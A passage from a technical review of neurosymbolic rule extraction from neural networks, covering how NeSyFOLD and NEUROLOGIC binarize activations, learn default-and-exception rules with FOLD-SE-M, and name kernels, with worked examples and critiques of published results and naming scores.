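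There are as many groups as kernels, and groups can overlap. Step 2 takes position into account, because two kernels are similar only if they respond in the same places, but step 4 discards this information.

Averaging the norms of a group of kernels can separate images that a single kernel can't. If the bed kernel above had a partner with a norm of 12.0 on image C and 6.0 on image D, the group's average norms would be 10.45 and 7.35, increasing the gap between the two images from 0.2 to 3.1.

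Padalkar and Gupta compared both versions on photographs of places, handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Images | Classes | Conditions, single kernels | Conditions, groups | Fidelity, single kernels | Fidelity, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 28 | 11 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 49 | 31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
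| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 26 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 60 | 53 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 131 | 83 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 78 | 184 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Digits | 10 | 271 | 216 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 418 | 320 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Except with the ten kinds of room, grouping shortened the rule sets by 12% to 61% and barely changed fidelity. These lengths count each group as one condition, however many kernels it contains, so some of the complexity has moved from the rules into the definitions of their predicates.

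In the ten-room experiment, the rule learner found no usable rules in two of the five runs with single kernels and one of the five with groups. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with counting failed runs as zero. If so, the successful runs had a fidelity of about 0.38 with single kernels and 0.41 with groups, and rule sets of about 130 and 230 conditions, respectively. Most of the large fidelity gain that Padalkar and Gupta credit to grouping would then come from having one fewer failed run.

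### Thresholds chosen for each class

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, use the classes to choose both the units and their thresholds. For a class c and a threshold t, they define a unit's purity as

purity = (share of inputs in c with activation at or above t) + (share of all other inputs with activation below t)

A unit that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2. A unit with a purity of 1 is useless, because any unit can reach 1 with a threshold so low that every input exceeds it. For each class, NEUROLOGIC finds the threshold that gives each unit its highest purity, then keeps the k units with the highest purity.

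Suppose images A and B from the example are bedrooms and the other three are bathrooms. NeSyFOLD's threshold of 8.81 has a purity of 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67, because image C is on the wrong side. A threshold of 12.4 has a purity of 2. This threshold best separates the labelled classes by the unit's activation, but the network itself need not process activations above and below it differently.

The next step is to record which of a class's predicates are true for each of its inputs. Each distinct pattern becomes a flat rule. With four predicates, the inputs of a class might produce only the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101. The three resulting rules amount to "p1 and p2, and at least one of p3 and p4". Because even good predicates are sometimes true for inputs from the wrong class, Geng and colleagues then use a decision-tree learner to select a shorter set of rules.

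They applied this to DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, which someone else had already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT puts a special token at the start of each text, and NEUROLOGIC takes its activations from there. With 15 predicates per class, the results for each layer were as follows:

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Number of rules |
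|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The network's accuracy was 80.59%, so the rules from the last layer are almost as accurate, but their fidelity could be anywhere from 61% to almost 100%. The average purity of the predicates rose from about 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last, and five predicates per class were often enough. Still, the 114 rules contain about 540 conditions in total, more than NeSyFOLD needed for 43 kinds of traffic sign.

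The finished rules contain few negated conditions. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that the units act as selective filters, which respond to specific patterns instead of suppressing irrelevant ones. But negated conditions may be rare largely because of how they select the units. A unit qualifies for "sadness" only if it's more active on sad tweets than on others. Activity in a unit that responds to joy is good evidence against sadness, but that unit would never qualify, so the rules can't contain an exception like "sadness, unless the joy unit is active".

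Geng and colleagues relate the predicates to words by hiding one word of a tweet at a time and checking whether a predicate changes from true to false. In the first two layers, the words that mattered for "sadness" were mostly common ones like "the" and "i", while in the last layer they were words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". The word-based rules classified tweets for sadness with an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that get flagged. EmoLex, a general list of emotion words, scored 0.297, but it is a weak baseline because nobody had adapted it to these tweets. The rules' score is low enough to suggest that the words capture only part of what makes the predicates true.

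NEUROLOGIC also did well on small networks. On data about breast cancer patients, it took 6 seconds and reached 92.7% fidelity, while CGXPLAIN, a method that extracts rules layer by layer, took 463 seconds and reached 94.7%. NEUROLOGIC did worse on an artificial task in which the answer depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is high, with 89.6% accuracy against CGXPLAIN's 96.7%. This is possibly because purity is measured for each unit separately, which can miss units that are informative only in combination.

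### What the facts leave out

The two-unit network from the beginning of the report shows why some of the loss is permanent. It outputs "bedroom" if its bed activation b is greater than its bathtub activation t. It therefore outputs "bedroom" for an image with b = 0.9 and t = 0.6, and "bathroom" for an image with b = 0.6 and t = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, both units are active on both images, so the two images produce identical facts, which don't record which activation was greater. No set of rules over these facts, however long, can reproduce both outputs.

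Taking the norm also removes information about position. The same responses give the same norm whether they occur at the top of an image or at the bottom. The later layers of VGG16 receive each position as a separate input, so the original network can use this information.

The effect of binarizing activations depends on whether the network uses the information that binarization removes. *CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose final layer uses only the sign of each incoming activation, so replacing these activations with their signs didn't reduce accuracy at all. Describing the resulting bits in terms of the input was harder. On photographs of house numbers, the best rules got 87.52% of the bits right, or about 32 of 256 wrong on an average image. For ordinary networks, one can add a training loss that pushes activations towards 0 or 1, as in *Symbolic rule extraction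 from attention guided sparse representations in vision transformers*.

Another option is to keep the activations as numbers. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) replaces the top of a network with a tree whose branches test weighted sums of a few features. A single test, b − t > 0, would reproduce the two-unit network exactly. However, readers of such a tree have to interpret weighted sums instead of statements like "bed is active".

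The loss tends to grow with the number of classes. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the additional kernels needed to represent more classes, which NeSyFOLD also has to binarize. Another likely reason is that each kernel has only one threshold. Suppose a desk kernel typically has a norm of 2 on hotel rooms, 6 on home offices and 10 on offices. A threshold of 4 would separate hotel rooms from the other two classes, and a threshold of 8 would separate offices, but NeSyFOLD can't use both. With only two of these classes, one threshold would be enough. NEUROLOGIC avoids part of this problem because it can give the same unit a different threshold for each class.

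However, fidelity also varied between tasks with the same number of classes, so that number can't be the whole explanation. In the grouping experiments, fidelity was 0.91 for ten digits and 0.23 for ten kinds of room. With three classes, it was 0.94 for desert roads, forest roads and streets but 0.83 for desert roads, driveways and highways. Classes that differ mainly in degree probably lose more fidelity than classes with distinctive features. The network's own accuracy on the ten rooms was also only 70%, and Padalkar and colleagues note that its poorly trained kernels added noise to the table.

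To fix this, they learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. Fidelity for the ten rooms was then 0.46, twice the figure from the grouping experiments, which used all 40,000 training images. But these images are likely to be the most typical. A table made from them has less noise, but probably also fewer of the unusual cases from which a learner could discover an exception.

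## Learning defaults and exceptions from the table of facts

NeSyFOLD finds rules in its table of active and inactive kernels using FOLD-SE-M, a general rule learner that treats a column of kernel activations the same way as a column of census answers. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) describes the core algorithm. The "M" stands for an extension to more than two classes, which Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022) had developed for an earlier version in *FOLD-RM*.

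### How the algorithm builds a rule

Besides the kernels, the table has a target column that gives each image's class. A rule covers an image if all its conditions hold for that image. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick the class with the most images in the table. Its images are the positive examples and all the others are the negative examples.
2. Start with a rule that has no conditions and therefore covers everything.
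3. Add the condition with the best score, such as "kernel 54 is active" or "kernel 3 is inactive".
4. Repeat step 3 on the images still covered, until the covered negatives (false positives) number at most "ratio" times the covered positives (true positives).
5. If false positives remain, swap the two groups. The false positives become the positive examples, the true positives become the negative examples, and the algorithm calls itself on them. The rules it finds define an abnormality predicate, say ab1, and the original rule gets the extra condition "not ab1".
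6. Discard the rule if it covers fewer positive examples than a minimum called "tail".
7. Otherwise, set aside the positive examples it covers and go back to step 1.

The call in step 5 can itself reach step 5, which produces exceptions to exceptions. The rules for ab1 can only use abnormality predicates from calls nested inside the call that produces those rules, so no predicate can depend on its own negation and the program is always stratified.

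Wang and Gupta call their score Magic Gini Impurity. The formula they print for it doesn't give the scores in their own worked example, but this one matches all of them:

score = −(√(tp · fp) + √(tn · fn)) / (tp + fp + tn + fn)

Here tp and fp are the numbers of positive and negative examples for which the condition holds, and fn and tn are the numbers of positive and negative examples for which it fails. The best possible score is 0. The algorithm ignores any condition that would misclassify more examples than it classifies correctly.

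When Wang and Gupta used this score in an older algorithm instead of information gain, the usual choice, the average rule set shrank from 38.9 conditions to 18.8 and accuracy stayed at 0.88. The same change did not make decision trees smaller, and Wang and Gupta leave the reason open.

### Twelve images by hand

Suppose the table has three kernels and twelve images:

| Number of images | bed | bathtub | pillow | Class |
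|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | bedroom |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | bedroom |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | bathroom |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | bathroom |

The ratio is 0.5 and tail is 1. Each class has six images, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to break a tie, so let it start with "bedroom". The leading candidates in each search are:

| Search | Positive examples | Negative examples | Condition | True positives | False positives | Score |
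|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 bedrooms | 6 bathrooms | bed | 6 | 2 | −0.29 |
| 1 | | | pillow | 1 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 1 | | | not bathtub | 5 | 4 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 2 bathrooms | 6 bedrooms | bathtub | 2 | 1 | −0.18 |
| 2 | | | pillow | 0 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1 bedroom | 2 bathrooms | pillow | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first search, "bed" wins. It covers two bathrooms by mistake, and the limit is 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the algorithm stops adding conditions and swaps the groups. It now looks for something that picks out the two bathrooms from the six bedrooms. "Bathtub" does this best, with one false positive against a limit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Another swap leaves one bedroom to separate from two bathrooms, and "pillow" does so perfectly. The result is a default with two levels of exceptions:

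```
bedroom :- bed, not ab1.
ab1 :- bathtub, not ab2.
ab2 :- pillow.
```

This derivation would fail with the formula that Wang and Gupta print, tp · fp / (tp + fp)² + tn · fn / (tn + fn)². Lower values should be better, and in the second search the formula gives 0.20 for "pillow" and 0.22 for "bathtub". The algorithm would then choose "pillow", which covers neither of the two bathrooms.

The six bathrooms are still in the table. With no bedrooms left to avoid, "not bed", "not bathtub" and "not pillow" all score 0, and the algorithm keeps the first of equals. If "bed" is the first column, it produces these two rules:

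```
bathroom :- not bed.
bathroom :- bed.
```

With a tail of 2, the algorithm discards the rule for ab2 because it covers only one image. The bedroom with a bathtub and a pillow then falls under ab1. The next rule would be "bathroom :- not pillow", which doesn't cover that image either, and one image is too few for a rule of its own. The image would therefore get no class, which Wang and colleagues count as a failure to classify.

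### Rules that depend on their place in the list

The rule "bathroom if bed" makes sense only because the interpreter uses whichever class rule applies first. It means "a bathroom, if bed is active and no earlier rule fired". Without the ordering, an ordinary bedroom would count as both a bedroom and a bathroom.

Wang and colleagues show how to write the ordering into the program. Each rule body gets its own predicate, and each rule then requires all the earlier ones to fail. In their example about animal habitats, where the first rule assigns mammals other than whales to land, the second becomes:

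`habitat(X,water) :- habitat_2(X), not habitat_1(X).`

Every rule after the first therefore has all the rules above it as unwritten exceptions. A reader has to keep these exceptions in mind, but the size of the rule set doesn't include them.

Even the designers of a system can lose track of them. In their workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues present a set of six class rules for forest roads, driveways and desert roads. Three of them are:

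```
2. driveway :- house5_building2.
5. driveway :- not house5_building2, not road2.
6. forest_road :- not road2.
```

They explain that rule 6 catches unusual forest roads that fit none of the rules above it, but rule 6 can never fire. It needs road2 to be inactive, and in that case rule 2 fires if house5_building2 is active and rule 5 fires if it is inactive. A bedroom and bathroom rule set in a longer version of the NeSyFOLD paper has a more obvious example of a rule that can never fire, with "bathroom :- not bed3" followed directly by "bedroom :- not bed3".

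These dead rules probably come from step 7. The learner seems to set aside only the images that a rule classifies correctly, so a bedroom image that an earlier rule classifies as a bathroom stays in the table. The learner then generates a rule for that image that the interpreter never reaches.

### The justification for a single prediction

To explain one prediction, NeSyFOLD uses s(CASP), an interpreter that starts from a question and works backwards through the rules until it has a proof. The user lists the image's facts, asks for its class and gets the proof in stilted English. Padalkar and colleagues show one for a photograph that fell under the first of the road rules:

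```
forest_road :- trees2, not house4, not ab1.
ab1 :- not trees3, house3_building1.
```

According to the printed justification, "forest_road" holds because trees2 holds and there is no evidence that house4 or ab1 holds. There is no evidence for ab1 because trees3 holds. This is enough to defeat ab1, so s(CASP) doesn't need to check the other condition, house3_building1, and the proof doesn't mention it.

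Such a proof is exact for the hybrid model, but Padalkar and colleagues also offer it as an explanation of the original network's prediction. Their rule sets for these three kinds of road had an average fidelity of 0.89, so for about one image in nine, s(CASP) would prove a class different from the network's prediction.

The proof can also mislead when it comes from a rule further down the list. In the twelve-image example, the only justification for the two bathrooms with an active bed kernel would be that "bathroom" holds because "bed" holds. The rewritten program would give a better justification because it also has to prove that the earlier rules fail.

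### Reading a published rule set aloud

One of the shortest rule sets that Padalkar and colleagues publish separates bedrooms from bathrooms. It comes from a network they had retrained so that each class relies on few kernels. Here swt is short for a kernel labelled "sink, wall, toilet":

```
bedroom :- not swt, not ab1, not ab2.
bathroom :- not bed1.
bathroom :- not bed2_floor1.
ab1 :- not bed1, wall4, not bed3.
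ab2 :- wall3, not wall2.
```

The first rule classifies an image as a bedroom by default if the sink-and-toilet kernel is inactive. The first exception applies when two bed kernels are inactive and a wall kernel is active, which makes sense because a picture with plenty of wall and no bed is poor evidence for a bedroom. An image that the first rule doesn't cover is classified as a bathroom if either bed1 or bed2_floor1 is inactive, and gets no class if both are active.

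The second exception is much harder to understand. It blocks "bedroom" when one kernel labelled "wall" is above its threshold and another is below, which read literally means that there is a wall and there isn't a wall. The two kernels might respond to different surfaces, perhaps tiles and wallpaper, but the names don't show this.

The learner could have arrived at this rule because the pair of kernels scored well at separating some bathrooms from a larger number of bedrooms among the images without an active sink-and-toilet kernel. The training set had 8,000 images and tail was 0.5%, so 40 bathrooms would have been enough to support the rule.

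Some exceptions are easier to understand. A rule set for three kinds of room, extracted from a network retrained in the same way, includes "kitchen :- cabinet2, not ab1" and "ab1 :- not cabinet1, bed1". Under these rules, a room is a kitchen if one cabinet kernel is active, unless the bed kernel is also active and the other cabinet kernel is inactive.

With five kinds of room and an ordinary network, the rule set is too large to read aloud practically. It has 9 class rules and 50 exception rules, with exceptions nested up to four deep. The first rule for dining rooms starts from a cabinet kernel and the first for kitchens from a chair kernel, so correct classification depends mostly on the exceptions.

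### Human labels or network outputs

What all these rules describe depends partly on whether the target column holds the human labels or the classes that the network assigned. Padalkar and colleagues write only that they give the binarized table to FOLD-SE-M, and there seems to be no public NeSyFOLD code that would show which they used.

The class given to the learner for each row of the table is more likely the human label than the network's output, but the evidence is indirect. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says that the learner receives the table along with the "target class" of each row. Elsewhere in the paper, an image's target class is the one the network should learn during training, which is the human label. However, NeSyFOLD's design follows ERIC, whose top-level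 rules predict the network's output.

The published results also don't show whether NeSyFOLD's rules were trained on the network's outputs or on human labels. Their fidelity to the network is up to seven percentage points higher than their accuracy on the labels, as one might expect if they were trained on the network's outputs. But rules trained on human labels could show a similar gap if they share some of the network's mistakes.

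The choice of column affects exceptions more than defaults, because the two columns differ only on images the network gets wrong. For bedrooms and bathrooms, the network was right on 97% of test images. If it did equally well on the training images, the columns would differ on about 240 of 8,000 rows. That would rarely change a rule that covers thousands of images, but it could create or remove an exception that needs only 40.

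Suppose that, among the twelve images, the network classifies the two bathrooms with an active bed kernel as bedrooms. If the target column holds the network's outputs, "bed" separates the classes perfectly, and the learner returns "bedroom :- bed" and "bathroom :- not bed". If the column holds the human labels, the learner returns the version with a bathtub exception and a pillow exception, which correct a mistake that the network still makes.

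If the column holds human labels, the learning step does not fit NeSyFOLD's rules to the original network's outputs, so only a fidelity test can show how closely the two agree.

### Whether the rules are defaults

The programs NeSyFOLD learns work as decision lists, in which each rule assigns a class if its conditions hold and otherwise the next rule is tried. They are written as default rules, which Wang and colleagues argue closely represent human thinking. But a default conclusion is withdrawn only when new information arrives, and none arrives in NeSyFOLD because every image comes with a value for every kernel. When s(CASP) prints that there is "no evidence" for house4, the system has measured house4 and found it inactive, so "not" works as ordinary negation.

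The twelve-image table shows that such a list may not need exceptions at all. If the algorithm breaks the opening tie in favour of "bathroom", the same steps with the same settings lead to this program:

```
bathroom :- not bed.
bedroom :- not bathtub.
bathroom :- not pillow.
bedroom :- bed.
```

This program gives the same class as the earlier program for all eight combinations of the three kernels, but has no abnormality predicates. Whether a bathtub is an exception to a rule about beds depends here on an arbitrary choice between two equally common classes.

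The ratio can have the same effect. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.5, two false positives would be too many for "bedroom :- bed", so the algorithm would add "not bathtub" as an ordinary condition and get "bedroom :- bed, not bathtub". In the published rule set with the puzzling wall exception, "not swt" likewise reads like an exception but belongs to the default part.

Whether the rules are defaults in the weaker, everyday sense of normally holding also depends on the ratio. The learner adds exceptions only once the false positives are within the limit, so with a ratio r, the default part of a rule with exceptions is right on at least 1/(1 + r) of the images it covers at that stage. For r = 0.5, that is two thirds. Padalkar and colleagues used 0.8 for most of their three-class tasks, which guarantees about 56%. For the bedroom and bathroom rules, they report 0.8 in one place and 0.3 in another.

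The ratio was 5 for five kinds of room and 10 for ten kinds. The guarantees are then 17% and 9%, which is less than one would get by assigning every image to one class. With five equally common classes, a rule without conditions has four false positives for every true positive, so it already meets the limit. The learner can therefore stop after a single condition that is only slightly more common in the right class than elsewhere. This is probably why the first seven class rules for the five rooms have only one condition each, apart from their exceptions. It would be a misreading to take such a rule to mean "a room with an active chair kernel is normally a kitchen".

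Defaults in the full sense appear when facts can be missing, as they often are in the tables for which Wang and Gupta built the algorithm. From the passenger records of the Titanic, it learned two rules for who died:

```
died :- not female.
died :- third_class, female, not fare_at_most_23.25.
```

The learner treats a comparison with a missing number as false. A woman in third class whose fare is unknown therefore satisfies "not fare_at_most_23.25", and the program concludes that she died. If someone later learns that she paid 7, the program withdraws that conclusion and predicts that she survived. NeSyFOLD's rules could withdraw conclusions in the same way if a person typed in a partial description of a scene, but not when the facts come from a network that has processed the whole image.

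### What an exception corresponds to

The learner has no access to the network's weights. It creates an exception when a rule covers false positives, and picks whichever columns separate them from the true positives. The exception could still describe something inside the network. For example, a bathtub kernel might have a strong negative weight towards "bedroom", as input c had towards y in the three-input unit.

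If the twelve-image table also had a "tiles" kernel that was active on exactly the same images as "bathtub", the two columns would get the same scores in every search, and the exception would go to whichever came first. The network might give a large weight to one of these kernels and none to the other, but the rule would be the same whichever kernel had the weight.

Some exceptions don't reflect a stable pattern in the data. Wang and Gupta show this for FOLD-R++, which preceded FOLD-SE and had no tail setting. They trained it to predict from census records whether a person earned at most $50,000 a year. It learned three income rules and six exception rules. In a test set of about 6,500 people, five of the exception rules applied to nobody and the sixth applied to two people. FOLD-SE, with its new score and a tail of 0.5%, learned only two income rules and no exceptions, and accuracy remained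 at 0.85.

They also report that FOLD-SE's rules barely change when it is trained on a different part of the same data. This holds for the census records, where the number of conditions was the same in all ten trials. On a heart disease dataset with 270 patients, however, rule sets averaged 9.1 conditions with a standard deviation of 8.5. Exceptions are based on the smallest groups of examples, so they are probably among the first parts of a rule set to change. NeSyFOLD's training sets are much larger, but a tail of 0.5% still allows exceptions based on a few dozen images.

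Every reachable exception is part of how the hybrid model classifies, because the interpreter checks it before assigning a class. For the original network, an exception is at most a hypothesis about which kernels count against a class. The bed exception to the kitchen rule is a reasonable hypothesis, and it can be tested by changing only the bed kernel's activation and checking whether the network's score for "kitchen" changes.

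## Naming the predicates

NeSyFOLD's learner produces rules about numbered kernels. A separate step then assigns names such as "bed1" and "wall3", but only to the kernels that appear in the finished rules.

### How NeSyFOLD chooses a name

The naming step uses photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined and named the objects in each picture. For each kernel, it works as follows:

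1. Find the ten annotated images on which the kernel has the highest norm.
2. Enlarge the kernel's feature map to the size of the image and use it as a mask, which keeps only the region where the kernel responded.
3. For each kind of object in the image, calculate what share of the masked region it fills.
4. Add up these shares over the ten images and normalize the totals.
5. Name the kernel after the object with the highest score, together with every other object whose score is within a chosen margin of it.

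Padalkar and colleagues give the example of a kernel with scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.4, which door just reaches, so the kernel is named "cabinets1 door1". The digits only distinguish kernels from one another, so if another kernel were already called "cabinets1", this one would be "cabinets2 door1". With a margin of 0.05, the name would be "cabinets1" alone.

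A double name does not specify how its parts combine. The kernel might respond to cabinets and, separately, to doors, or to the flat wooden panels that both have. Names also get longer as a kernel's meaning gets less clear. If the top four objects had similar scores, say 0.20, 0.17, 0.15 and 0.12, a margin of 0.1 would put all four into the name.

### A score that favours large objects

Padalkar and colleagues call the score in step 3 intersection over union. That measure divides the overlap of two regions by the total area they cover between them, but the formula in the paper divides by the masked region only. The difference matters for large objects. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels, with a small mirror entirely inside it and a large wall partly inside it:

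| Object | Pixels in the object | Pixels inside the mask | NeSyFOLD's score | True intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 5,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Mirror | 400 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

NeSyFOLD would call this kernel "wall" at a margin of 0.05, while the true measure clearly favours "mirror".

Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) did use the true measure. It binarizes a unit's activations, compares them pixel by pixel with the annotations of a whole dataset, and picks the concept with the highest intersection over union. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as perhaps the first automatic method for naming units in vision models.

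Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show what goes wrong with the other denominator. They imagine a unit that is active only on pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Candidate names then score as follows:

| Name | Share of active images that show it | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
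| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds only to pets, the first score is no lower for "animal" than for "pet", because it leaves out images of animals that don't activate the unit. A test on real units doubled the number of images labelled with each unit's correct concept by adding the label to random images, then checked whether the score fell. Intersection over union fell for 99.8% of units, while the first score, the share of active images that have the label, never fell. NeSyFOLD's score is the same share, counted in pixels instead of images, so it is also biased towards names that are too general.

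One published rule set shows how far names can go wrong. It separates desert roads, forest roads and streets using 18 kernels, and 15 of them are called "building". Three of its rules are:

```
forest_road :- building9, not ab1, not ab2.
desert_road :- building5, not ab3.
forest_road :- building8.
```

Wrong kernel names probably explain why these rules make little intuitive sense. If the annotated photographs included many streets and few forest or desert roads, the top ten images for most kernels would be streets, where buildings fill much of any region. When Townsend and colleagues labelled kernels by hand for the same three classes, they found kernels for grass and trees. Mislabelled units also appeared when the approach was extended to vision transformers. Padalkar and colleagues remark that their rule sets make less intuitive sense as the number of classes grows and accuracy drops,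 but that can't be the reason here, since this task has only three classes and its average fidelity was 0.94, the highest they report.

### The adherence test

Padalkar and colleagues checked whether the names they gave the kernels fit. For each of three tasks with three classes, they took one rule set from an ordinary network and one from a network retrained so that each class relies on few kernels. They named the kernels with margins of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. For each test image that the hybrid model classified correctly, they found the rule that had fired and the kernels that were active in it. They looked at the image through each kernel's mask and counted a success if they could see at least one object from that kernel's name.

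The share of successes, called adherence, rose with the margin on every task, which is almost automatic because a longer name gives more chances of success. The comparison between the networks is more informative, because the retrained network had higher adherence overall even though its names contained fewer objects at every margin. Sparse training therefore seems to produce kernels that are easier to name.

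Adherence is a lenient test of the names. The kernels with the least clear meaning have the longest names, which are the easiest to confirm. Leaving out misclassified images removes many cases where a kernel responded to the wrong thing. There is also no baseline for how often a randomly chosen name would pass, and a wall is visible in almost any region of a room photograph.

The test also covers only active kernels, so nobody checked whether "not bed" was true of a picture without a bed. Negated conditions are common in default rules. In the bedroom and bathroom rule set from the previous section, six of the eight conditions on kernels are negated.

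### What ten images leave out

The ten images with the highest norms are extreme cases, but a predicate is true for every image whose norm is above the threshold. In the earlier threshold example, the bed kernel was active on three of five images. At the same rate, the predicate would be true for 7,200 of the 12,000 training images in a three-class task, although its name would be based on only ten of them.

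This is a particular problem for units with several meanings. Suppose a kernel has norms of 12 to 16 on beds and 9 to 11 on striped sofas, with a threshold of 8.81. Its top ten images all show beds, so it is named "bed", but the predicate is also true for striped sofas. NeSyFOLD allows several objects in a name because kernels can represent more than one concept, but the name can only include objects that appear in the top ten images.

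Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how quickly names stop fitting as activations get weaker. They studied the last hidden layer of a network that recognises scenes, whose units already had names from an earlier study. They collected images by searching Google for each name, then counted how often a unit was active on images that did not show what its name refers to:

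| Activation, relative to the unit's maximum | "Building" unit, images without a building | "Central reservation" unit, images without one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| Above 20% | 39.6% | 58.0% |
| Above 40% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
| Above 60% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

The "building" unit was active on 89% of images of buildings, but also on most images without a building. If one image in ten shows a building, then out of 1,000 images, the unit is active on 89 of the 100 with a building and on about 651 of the 900 without one. Only 12% of the images that activate it show a building, barely more than the 10% of all images that do. A stricter threshold makes the name more accurate but misses more buildings.

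Dalal and colleagues found that their "buffet" unit exceeds 20% of its maximum on about 12% of images without a buffet, and they mistakenly conclude that at most about 12% of detections at this level are wrong. They confuse the share of buffet-free images that activate the unit with the share of activating images that have no buffet. If one image in a hundred showed a buffet, more than 90% of the detections would be wrong, even if the unit detected every buffet.

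Three units named "skyscraper" were each active on 52% to 70% of images without a skyscraper. All three were active together on only 29% of those images, and on 95% of images with a skyscraper. A rule that requires several kernels with the same name may therefore match that name better than any one of the kernels does.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the same naming method to a network that recognizes ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. They confirmed a unit's name if at least 80% of the images Google returned for that name activated the unit. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 units, and 29 of these units also responded significantly more strongly to images for their own name than to images for other names. The unit named "sink" was active on 96% of sink images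 and 53% of other images.

Even a name that passes both checks may be too narrow. One of the 29 units is called "broccoli, cheese", and a unit that responded to food in general would probably have passed under that name too. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in scores that compare a unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept. When they randomly removed half of the correct labels, one such score fell for only about 60% of units.

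### Testing names on the whole range of activations

Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 scores and found that five reliably penalised both names that were too general and names that were too specific. These five include intersection over union and the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the named concept across all inputs. Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images may contain no examples.

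Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of their crowd study by showing raters more of the images that a model predicted would be informative, and correcting for the uneven sampling in the calculation. They compared five naming methods on 100 units from each of two networks, with 90 images per unit and two raters per image. The best method had an average correlation of 0.19, which means that the presence of the named concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. The other four, including two built on large language models, scored between 0.12 and 0.16.

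The true figures may be somewhat higher, because raters were wrong about 13% of the time. The two networks were also trained on ImageNet, a dataset of objects and animals, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection's vocabulary may be better suited to networks trained on scenes, like NeSyFOLD's. They think the language-model methods did no better than simpler methods partly because they use only the strongest activations, so their names don't fit the weaker ones. The winning method fits its names to the whole range of activations.

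Single units may be the wrong thing to name. Sparse autoencoders split a layer's activity into many features, which should in theory have one meaning each. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this for vision models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided images into patches and had one model caption every patch. They then gave a language model the captions from five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activations, and the model proposed a concept. The language model used this concept to predict the feature's activations on ten more images, half strongly activating and half random.

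Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability were mostly inconsistent with this score and with one another. In a user study, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the study used only 14 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

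It is unclear how much the features themselves contribute to the low scores. The captions discard visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, and a feature may respond consistently to a particular texture that is hard to describe in words. But the scores could also be inflated, because mixing top images with random ones is one of the sampling schemes that Oikarinen and colleagues found to score general names too highly. These results give little reason to expect that replacing kernels with sparse features would by itself solve the naming problem.

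### Other ways to find a name

Padalkar and colleagues suggest that when nobody has annotated suitable images, a segmentation model such as SegGPT could outline the objects automatically. This saves labour, but the names would still come from the same ten images and the same score.

Multimodal models, which handle both images and text, can generate names that are not on any fixed list of objects. The names depend heavily on the input images. In an example from *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model described a unit as responding to "indoor settings or rooms" when given whole images, and to lamps when given images weighted by the unit's activation. NeSyFOLD's mask serves the same purpose as this weighting.

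Masking does not help when two things occupy the same region. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that responds to cartons but gets the name "cat" because its top images show cats sitting in cartons. For each top image, they look for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its mean. In this example, that might be a cat without a carton. They then show both sets to a vision-language model and ask what is present in the first set and absent from the second.

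They also use the pairs to choose between candidate names. An encoder turns each image and each name into a vector of length 1, with similar meanings pointing in similar directions. If p is the vector of a top image and n that of its partner, they replace p with

p − γ (p · n) n

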